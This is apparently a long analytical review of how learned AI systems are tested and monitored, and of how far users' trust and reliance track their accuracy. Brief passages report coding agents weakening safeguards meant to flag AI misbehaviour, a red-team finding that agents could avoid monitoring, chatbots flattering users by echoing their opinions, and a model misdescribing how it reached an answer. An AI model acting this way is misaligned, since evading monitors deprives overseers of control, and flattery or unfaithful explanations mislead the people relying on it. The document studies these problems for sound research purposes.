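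Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If testers start with no useful opinion about the failure rate and then see T hours without a failure, the chance that the next t hours will also be free of failures is

T/(T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another 10 is about 99%. A good record therefore supports confidence only for a period much shorter than the record. The formula behind these figures does not depend on how the software was written.

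Conventional software has also met conditions that its testers missed. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system's tests against aircraft included a few live interceptions, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Razin and Alexander recount that friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features absent from the tests. The Patriot misclassified two of these aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three people. Its nine successes against real missiles gave no evidence of how often it would make this kind of mistake.

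An update can also make earlier evidence of reliability inapplicable, even in a system that does not use machine learning. Cummings argues that Boeing treated the 737 MAX as a mature aircraft because versions of the 737 had flown for over 50 years, although its new control software was nothing like that of the older planes. Regulators grounded the aircraft after two fatal crashes.

### What a specification adds

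If testing is equally weak for learned and conventional software, the view that learned systems are harder to verify has to depend on the other evidence that engineers have for conventional software. They have a specification, which states what the program must do for every permitted input, and they can read the code.

In conventional software, a specification defines what counts as a failure, even for inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers can also read the code to see which other inputs a test result applies to. If a program handles all temperatures above 38 degrees in the same branch, a test at 39 also covers 39.5. Engineers can find branches that no test has reached and trace which other parts of the program a change affects. For small programs, they can sometimes prove that the code meets the specification. A large learned model has no such branches that a reader could follow, so engineers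 have only experience to go on when they infer from one correct answer that the model will answer a similar case correctly.

In 2017, however, Katz and colleagues proved some safety properties of small neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as that the networks would not advise a certain turn under certain conditions. Each network had about 300 artificial neurons and a job narrow enough for someone to write down what it must never do. Nobody has a comparable description of a good answer to every question a person might type into a chatbot.

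But specification and review do not replace the missing 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could turn a careful development process into a number such as one failure in a billion hours. A specification can also be wrong. A flight management system that follows its rules exactly can still surprise a crew, and it would pass any review that compared the code with the specification. Specification and review do give engineers a second line of evidence, which fails for different reasons than testing does. Someone who assesses a learned model has mostly test results, which stop being reliable evidence whenever the cases change. That is a disadvantage, but a smaller one than the contrast between "unpredictable AI" and "predictable software" suggests.

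The disadvantage is also smallest where the required reliability is modest. A hospital that wants to know whether an alarm catches 60% or 80% of its sepsis cases can test it on a few hundred cases. It would have to do the same if the alarm followed a written rule.

### Monitoring, standards and outside evaluators

Much of the evidence for a learned system's accuracy and reliability has to come after release. Suppose a company has people grade 100 randomly chosen cases a week and investigates whenever ten or more are wrong. If accuracy is still 95%, the company will investigate in about 3% of weeks. If accuracy has dropped to 86%, it will investigate in about 90% of weeks, so it would notice the drop quickly. The same grading is nearly useless for detecting a rise in rare failures. If the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the graders will see a failure only about once in ten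 weeks.

Monitoring also requires someone to recognise the system's mistakes. A hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but a person who acts on poor legal advice from a chatbot may never find out. The system can also change the evidence used to judge it. When a computer applies the Sepsis-3 definition, it counts a patient as possibly infected if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may lead doctors to order both, which makes the alert more likely to look correct. Prompt treatment might also prevent the organ damage that the definition requires, which makes a useful alert look false. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the alerts were live, but the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level, so these effects were probably small or cancelled each other out.

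With agents, the monitoring itself can fail. EconoTimes notes that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

Standards set out what evidence developers should collect. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats validity and reliability as the basis for other aspects of trustworthiness. It recommends testing systems under conditions like those of expected use and monitoring them afterwards, but sets no maximum failure rate. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and education, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and keep monitoring the system once it is on the market. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027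 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The stated accuracy will still hold only for cases like those in the provider's test.

Outside evaluators can examine what a score leaves out, such as how a company trained a model and what went wrong before release. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI then described agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Both companies can remove confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

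Outside researchers given access to a system can find faults that no benchmark would. The nearest equivalent in conventional engineering is independent code review. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers spent three weeks looking for gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. But a search for faults is not a random sample, so its findings cannot give a failure rate, and the rule of three does not apply if it finds nothing. Razin and Alexander argue that assessment has to be continuous because how much trust a system deserves depends on its task and surroundings, and both change.

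Developers can also design a system so that they need less evidence that its learned part is reliable. A program that searches for mathematical proofs can be wrong most of the time without doing harm if a separate program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones. An email agent that can only save drafts cannot send a bad message, whatever its error rate. In both cases, the part that has to be reliable is small and follows written rules, so engineers can specify it and read its code. This works only where someone can write down what a bad output looks like or a person can review each output, which excludes many of the things people ask chatbots to do.

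## Whether users' trust follows a system's accuracy

A person reviewing an AI system's answers can prevent harm only by noticing which ones are wrong. If they know the system is 95% accurate, they know how often to expect a mistake, but they still have to work out which answers are wrong. The benefit of a well-tested system therefore also depends on whether users follow it in the right cases.

### How researchers score reliance

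Suppose a system gives a user 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no questions, and 86 of them are right.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 80 | 10 |
| User rejects | 6 | 4 |

The user follows 80 of the 86 correct pieces of advice (93%) but rejects only 4 of the 14 wrong ones (29%). Accepting the other ten wrong ones is overreliance, and rejecting six correct ones is underreliance. The user accepts 90% of the advice overall, close to the system's accuracy of 86%, so on average their reliance looks well calibrated. But they get 84 answers right, two fewer than if they had accepted all the advice.

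This way of scoring doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's answer, because someone who would have given the same answer anyway gets credit for following good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments, ten of which used a different method. Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Researchers counted only the cases where either the participant's first answer or the system's advice was right, but not both.

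Suppose the user in the example answered first. In the 86 cases with good advice, they were right 66 times and wrong 20 times, and the advice led them to correct 14 of the 20 mistakes. In the 14 cases with bad advice, they were right eight times and kept their answer in four of those. Then

relative AI reliance = 14/20 = 70%

relative self-reliance = 4/8 = 50%

The table is unchanged, but the user now looks better at resisting bad advice. In the other six cases with bad advice, the user had made the same mistake as the system, so nothing alerted them to a problem. The advice also helped overall, since the user got only 74 answers right without it.

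Two of the 22 experiments used a third method, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the advice had a good or bad influence. Results from studies that score reliance differently are hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices as participants. Asking participants to answer before they see the advice also makes the experiment less like ordinary use, because people often ask a chatbot before they have an answer of their own.

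### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information and was more accurate. The model's forecasts of the students' success had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, while the participants' forecasts had a correlation of 0.16.

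Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw before choosing. The table shows how confident participants in one of these studies were in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Forecasts and results seen before choosing | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
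|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's results lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing their own results did not reliably lower their confidence in themselves. In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In three studies, this was true even of people who had seen it do better than the human forecaster. In the fourth, the difference for that group could have been due to chance.

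Trust in a system can become more accurate while the decision to use it gets worse, because that decision also depends on the alternative. In the study in the table, a forecast earned money only if it was within five percentiles of the true result. The model's forecasts met this target about 18% of the time, so anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to do much better had good reason to lose confidence in it. But switching to their own forecasts was a mistake, because those met the target about 14% of the time.

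Later studies narrowed the finding. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This is compatible with the earlier study, where participants who had not seen the model perform also had more confidence in it than in themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. In experiments by Rieger et al., one obvious error lowered trust in a machine no more than it lowered trust in a colleague. Aversion therefore seems to depend on what people have seen the algorithm do, what they can use instead and how much control they have over its output.

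Algorithm aversion is also not specific to AI. Dietvorst and colleagues counted any evidence-based forecasting formula or decision rule as an algorithm, and Logg and colleagues traced similar results back to 2002.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users may learn about a system's accuracy from a published figure or from their own experience. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the two. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's answer and could switch to it. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others were given no figure. Everyone saw the same answers from the model. After 20 of the 40 cases, a screen showed them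 their own score and that the model had been right 80% of the time so far.

Before this screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before the screen and about 1% afterwards. In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the researchers varied how often the model was right in the first 20 cases (55%, 80% or 100%). The more often it had been right, the more often people followed it in the next 20, whatever figure they had read at the start.

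Participants gave a lot of weight to a small sample. A score of 80% on 20 cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 98%, so it is only weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90%. The stated figures came from 500 cases, where a score of 90% has an interval from about 87% to 93%. If the new cases were like the old ones, participants should have changed their minds very little. But if they suspected that the new cases differed (distribution shift), their own 20 cases were the best evidence they had. The experiment can't show whether they were careless with statistics or sensibly cautious.

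In the first experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and others earned a flat fee, but this made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weak evidence about a doctor's decisions.

### Misjudging whether a system is improving

Most users never see a feedback screen and have to estimate accuracy from the errors they notice. Yin and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues (not the Yu who wrote the meta-analysis) on a simulated factory system that checked for faulty items. Participants' trust settled at a level that correlated with the system's accuracy, though its failures affected trust more than its successes did.

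Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, found that people can see a trend in a system's accuracy when there is none. In each of three experiments, the system was right 80% of the time in all three rounds, and participants estimated its accuracy after each round.

| The system's task | Participants | Estimated accuracy from first to last round |
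|---|---|---|
| Find faces in photos | 107 | Fell |
| Tell history texts from computer science texts | 144 | Rose |
| The same, with the rounds in varying order | 94 | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of error explains the difference. A missed face is plainly a mistake. In the text task, the system also listed the five words that had most influenced its answer, and which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so participants may have gradually come to agree with the system's choices. However, the face task had no comparable list, so the difference may have come from seeing this explanation rather than from how subjective the task was.

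The experiments also tested whether people trust a system less if they have to correct it. In an earlier version of the face experiment, participants who redrew the system's boxes around faces trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. In the extended version, these differences were no longer statistically significant, but those who redrew boxes had a more negative impression of how the system had changed. In the text experiments, the amount of feedback participants gave made no detectable difference.

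A user's feeling that a chatbot has recently got better or worse is weak evidence about its accuracy. The round had a small effect in the face experiment, but in the first text experiment it accounted for about 17% of the variation in people's estimates, even though the system's accuracy had not changed.

### Learning where a system fails

A user who knows where a system fails can do better than one who knows only how often it fails. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied what helps people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. How well people learn it depends on how simple the boundary is to describe, how consistently the system fails on the same kinds of cases, and how many features describe each case.

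A translation program that always fails on legal terms has a simple and consistent error boundary. A program that fails on about a third of them, with no visible pattern, is more accurate but harder to work with, because the user has to check every legal term or accept some mistakes.

An update can also make what users have learned about a system wrong. Suppose a photo classifier is right on all 80 daytime photos in a set and wrong on all 20 night-time ones. Its user has learned this, so they accept the daytime answers and classify the night-time photos by eye, getting 15 right. Together they score 95 out of 100. The updated version gets 90 right, including all the night-time photos, but makes ten mistakes on daytime photos. If the user keeps working the same way, the combined score falls to 85.

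| | System alone | User and system together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 95 |
| New version, user keeps old habits | 90 | 85 |
| New version, user accepts every answer | 90 | 90 |

The combined score has fallen by ten points even though the system has improved by ten. Even a user who learns to accept every answer does worse than before, because they cannot tell which daytime answers are wrong.

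In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), participants who received a more accurate model with a different error boundary did worse than those who kept the less accurate one, because they had to relearn when to trust the model. Updates that kept the old error boundary improved results.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. The paper proposed adding a penalty during training for mistakes that the old version did not make. Developers can raise this penalty to protect users' habits or lower it to gain accuracy. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailored the penalty to individual users. On average, some versions improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy and others made it worse, and results varied widely between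 users.

All of this work involved classifiers that did one job. Users of a chatbot have to learn an error boundary for every kind of task they give it, and one update may move them all. The research suggests that a provider could help by telling users which tasks the model does worse after an update, but the provider of a general-purpose model may not know.

### Confident wording and long answers

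Participants in the older experiments saw only a prediction, such as a percentile or a yes or no. A language model usually surrounds its answer with prose, and users may judge from that prose whether the answer is right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, or the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Chatbots don't normally show this probability. Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as for the sepsis alarms, where guessing scores 0.5.

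| Model and type of question | Share of answers right | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones, though the models' internal probabilities could help distinguish them. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

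The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. Participants who were used to getting mostly correct answers from chatbots would have overestimated accuracy on this set even if their general opinion of chatbots was reasonable. The models are also old, and newer ones would get more of the questions right. The poor separation is more worrying because it concerns individual answers rather than the average.

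In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths, each beginning with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People responded strongly to these words. They were also more confident when the explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when the model stated only how sure it was. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54, compared with 0.57 for the statement alone).

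The researchers then selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In those trials, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also notes that uncertain wording can change how much people rely on a language model, an effect Kim, Liao and colleagues examined in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024).

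Matching the wording to the model's confidence made participants' confidence in its answers better placed, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%.

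*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) supports this explanation with an experiment on more evenly matched partners. More than 1,500 people worked with AI systems about as accurate as they were, and together they did better than either did alone. Showing people the AI's confidence worked as well as any of the tested explanations of its answers.

### Warnings that apply to every answer

Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested several ways of telling people about the risks of using language models for health information. People who received these messages trusted the models less on every part of the trust scale, but felt just as able to decide when to rely on a model as people who received none. Participants rated their own ability, so the result doesn't show how well either group would have decided.

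The example of 100 pieces of advice shows how a general warning could do harm. Suppose the warning makes the user reject a tenth of the advice they would otherwise have accepted, without helping them tell which advice is wrong. They now accept 72 of the right pieces and 9 of the wrong ones. They reject 36% of the bad advice instead of 29%, but their right answers fall from 84 to 77. When a system is fairly accurate, users who become less trusting of all its advice will usually reject more additional good advice than bad.

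Such warnings can still be useful. Accepting a wrong answer about medication may do far more harm than rejecting a right one, and a warned user may ask a pharmacist instead of guessing. The warning's value then depends on whether it leads the user to check.

### When the system agrees with the user

People often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, which is reasonable if the adviser reached its view independently. Suppose a user is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and an independent adviser is right about 80%, whether or not the user is. When the two agree, the chance that they are right is

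(0.7 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

Now suppose the user states an opinion first. Half the time, the chatbot endorses it whether or not it is right, and the other half it answers as the independent adviser would. When the chatbot agrees, the user is right about 78% of the time, but a user who thinks the chatbot's judgment is independent will be 90% confident. If the chatbot always agrees, the user is right 70% of the time, the same as without the chatbot.

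One method for scoring reliance also misses this kind of flattery. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance count only cases where the user and the system first gave different answers. When a chatbot adopts an opinion the user has already given, their answers match and the case is not counted. In experiments, the advice is usually fixed before participants answer, so their opinions cannot affect it.

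Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which flattering AI seemed more intelligent and more moral to people. This suggests that when an AI agrees with users, they see it as more trustworthy as well as becoming more confident in its answer. If so, flattery worsens calibration both by making users too sure of one answer and by leading them to give too much weight to the next. An experiment could test this by giving two groups equally accurate advice that follows the user's stated opinion in only one group.

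Links to sources can mislead in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Users may trust an answer more just because they see a citation, but they have to read the source to get the benefit.

### Using AI more than trusting it

A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it (cited in Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026, *What Users Think of Generative AI*). So at least 20% of people used AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

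These figures come from a single survey, so they show a gap rather than a change over time. But use could easily grow while trust falls. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a week gets about one wrong answer a week if it is 90% accurate. If accuracy rises to 97% and they start asking 100 questions a week, they get about three. If memorable failures affect trust more than routine successes do, as in the simulated factory, this user may say they trust the chatbot less, even though it has improved and they have good reason to use it more.

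Low trust with heavy use is not necessarily a problem. A programmer who distrusts generated code, runs it and corrects it may be relying on AI sensibly. Someone who distrusts the code but submits it unread to meet a deadline could give the same survey answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what people do with the output.

People may also be unhappy with an AI product for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues analysed 17,012 app-store reviews of six AI apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most reviews about advertising (91%), logging in (89%), server reliability (83%) and subscription prices (73%) were negative. Their automated method was poor at recognising abstract subjects such as trust, so the reviews cannot show how much accuracy matters by comparison. Still, general satisfaction with an app may be a poor measure of trust in its answers.

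### Which of these failures are new

Supporters of the continuity view can point to precedents for much of this. People abandoned useful formulas after seeing them err, pilots trusted autopilots too much, and updates disrupted users' habits before machine learning. An airline can retrain its pilots before it installs new flight software, whereas a chatbot's users may not know that anything has changed. This difference makes the problem larger and more frequent, but not new in kind.

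The work on error boundaries is better evidence for the learned-systems view. When engineers edit a short written rule, such as the one for sepsis, they can often tell users exactly which cases the edit affects. Bansal and colleagues had to add a special penalty to discourage new mistakes in a learned system, and even that offers a trade-off rather than a guarantee. Learning therefore makes it harder to preserve both what users already know and engineers' test evidence.

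Machines that mislead through prose are new, but people have long dealt with confident speakers who turn out to be wrong. This resemblance doesn't necessarily support the social view, because the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments didn't need to see the model as a person to lower their confidence when they read "I am not sure". They only needed to understand the words, and a warning light labelled "low confidence" might have had the same effect.

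Flattery is the strongest candidate for a new kind of failure in automation. A milk pump's flow meter gave the same reading whatever the operator hoped to see, so the operator could use it to correct a mistaken belief. A chatbot that adapts its answer to the user's opinion is least useful when the user is wrong. Programmers could write a rule that makes a system flatter its users, but a model can also learn to agree with them without any developer intending it, if the people who rate its answers during training prefer to hear that they are right.

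## Whether transparency and explanations lead to better-placed trust

Many researchers hope that transparency will help users spot a system's mistakes. If people could see how a system works, or why it gave a particular answer, they might trust it only when it is right.

### Disclosure, readable models and explanations after the fact

The simplest form of openness is to disclose information about the system as a whole. Developers publish model cards, which report how well a model performs, and datasheets, which describe its data. These documents can help a hospital choose between two sepsis alarms, but they contain nothing about the patient whose alarm has just gone off. Users may also care more about who made a system than about how it works. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna in which residents helped to design a tool that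 showed their carbon footprints. The residents liked having details of the calculation, but they trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers, not a company, had made it.

Developers can choose a model that is simple enough to understand directly, such as a regression with a few inputs. Large models usually need a separate method to explain their predictions. For text, one method deletes words one at a time, records how the prediction changes and highlights the words whose removal changed it most. Another fits a simple model that imitates the large one only on cases similar to the one being explained. A language model can also explain its answer in ordinary prose.

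In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, plausible if people find it coherent and easy to understand, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and a faithful one may not be useful to the reader.

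### One prediction and its explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a readable model of apartment prices in New York City:

price = a constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Suppose a model predicts the price of an apartment with three bathrooms and 1,500 square feet, and the explanation is that the bathrooms added $1,050,000 and the floor area added $1,500,000. A user learns from this that the model would have predicted $700,000 less for the same apartment with one bathroom, and that the number of bedrooms made no difference. The explanation is perfectly faithful because it is the sum the model used to make the prediction.

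Suppose one such apartment has three bedrooms and another has one. Three bathrooms are normal in a three-bedroom apartment, and buyers will probably pay for them, but few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. The model predicts the same price for both and gives the same explanation, so a user cannot tell from the explanation which price to doubt. To find the mistake, the user has to know something about apartments and notice that the sum leaves out bedrooms.

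Highlighted text has a similar limit. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* includes a book review that an AI wrongly classified as positive, with 62.7% confidence. The screen highlighted the most positive sentence, but almost any mixed review contains a positive sentence. In a pilot study with beer reviews, the researchers noticed that participants could easily stop reading at a highlighted opening and miss a negative ending.

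### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) provides a standard for judging explanations. They argue that people always trust an AI system to do something specific, which the paper calls a contract. The contract might be that its predictions are correct, that it does not discriminate by race, or that it keeps data private. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Someone might therefore be right to trust a bank's model to keep their data private but wrong to trust it to treat applicants fairly.

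Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate diagnostic model and gives it an attractive interface. A doctor who trusts the model because of the interface may trust it about the right amount, but that trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

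Researchers can test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Warranted trust can come from a system's behaviour, such as its results on a good set of test cases, or from its reasoning. For trust based on reasoning, Jacovi and colleagues require that the user understand how the model really reasons and that this match what the user already considers good reasoning. A layperson can follow every step of a small decision tree for a rare disease without knowing whether the steps are sensible. A specialist's opinion of the tree is then a better basis for trust than the tree itself.

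By this standard, a good explanation should make people trust a poor system less. It can also make a system more useful without improving its accuracy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 90 of 100 cases of one kind but only 10 of 100 cases of another. Overall it is right half the time, no better than guessing. If an explanation reveals the pattern, a user can accept the model's answers in the first kind of case, reverse them in the second, and be right 90% of the time.

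### Readable models and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested their apartment-price models on 3,800 people in four experiments. The models used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either the calculation or only its result. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people judged 12 apartments. Most of them first guessed what the model would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own price. A fifth of the participants had no model. The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms, so the model priced them too high.

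People who saw the two-input model's calculation were best at guessing its predictions. But with ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-input model's results, and both groups would have done better by accepting the model's prices. The model mispriced the three-bathroom apartment, and people who could see a calculation corrected that price less than people who couldn't.

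The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States. In the third, participants priced every apartment themselves before they knew there would be a model, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the model whether or not they could see the calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distract people from the apartment itself.

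A pilot study suggests another possible drawback. People who had seen the two-input calculation estimated prices closer to the model's even before they saw its prediction, probably because they had learned its price per bathroom. People who have learned a model's method are a less independent check on it.

The participants were members of the public. An estate agent might have seen immediately that a third bathroom adds little value to a one-bedroom apartment. The experiments also used only one kind of model and one neighbourhood.

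### Explanations as persuasion

Earlier studies often found that explanations helped people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is this much more accurate, anything that persuades people to accept more of its advice raises their score, and leaving the decision to the AI would raise it further.

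The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer.

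On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the AI was right and harm them when it was wrong. These opposite effects can easily cancel out in the average. If an AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation that leads people to accept an additional 2% of its right answers and an additional 10% of its wrong ones adds about 1.7 correct decisions per hundred and removes 1.6.

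The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot its mistakes on these reviews without help, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but, as in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, their own answers did not reliably improve. Having a person write or select the explanations did not help either. Still, on the beer reviews, 70% of people who received these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

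### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether people use explanations better if the design makes them think first. The analysis covered 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. An attentive user could find this error by comparing the list with the photo.

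Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, which they could then change, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking to see it. The table shows how well people did at the first step, finding the main source of carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
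| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but for the full decision, which included the replacement, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (26% compared with 30%). When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still did much worse than people who had no AI. Thinking first also made almost no difference to accuracy over all meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw the explanation immediately and 67% if they had to think first. People who rely less on the AI apparently also reject more of its good advice.

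Like general warnings, designs of this kind make most sense where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

### Trust, explanations and evidence

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Yu found a similar correlation, 0.26, for transparency. Atf and Lewis's results varied a good deal between studies, and most of the systems studied were not generative AI.

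The correlation between explanations and trust doesn't measure whether the trust was warranted. If explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, as they should, the average correlation across equal numbers of both would be near zero. A strong positive correlation could mean that explanations persuade people to trust a system regardless of its quality.

The fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (also a chapter of Sun's thesis) comes closer to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, because it varied whether the AI was right. Each of 208 participants judged eight claims, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of them. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. The other two groups also saw written reasons, one for the verdict and the other for the AI's level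 of certainty.

| Written explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

The study found no reliable effect of explanations in making reliance more sensitive to the AI's correctness. Such an effect would have made the difference larger in the last two rows. Participants still rated both written explanations as more helpful than none.

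All participants could also open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They reported using this evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those without a written explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, versus 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading.

In earlier studies, only about 10% to 28% of people followed links to sources. In this study, the documents were easier to check because they were in the same window as the claim, but people may also take more care when their task is to check facts. It is unclear from this study how much the evidence improved decisions, because every participant had it. Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

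### Reasons written by a language model

A language model learns to write explanations from human examples and raters' preferences. This training doesn't usually include checking the explanation against the calculations that produced the answer. The model may therefore give the reason a person would typically give, even if it reached the answer another way.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, it partly used a kind of lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Both methods can give 95, so checking the sum could not have revealed the difference.

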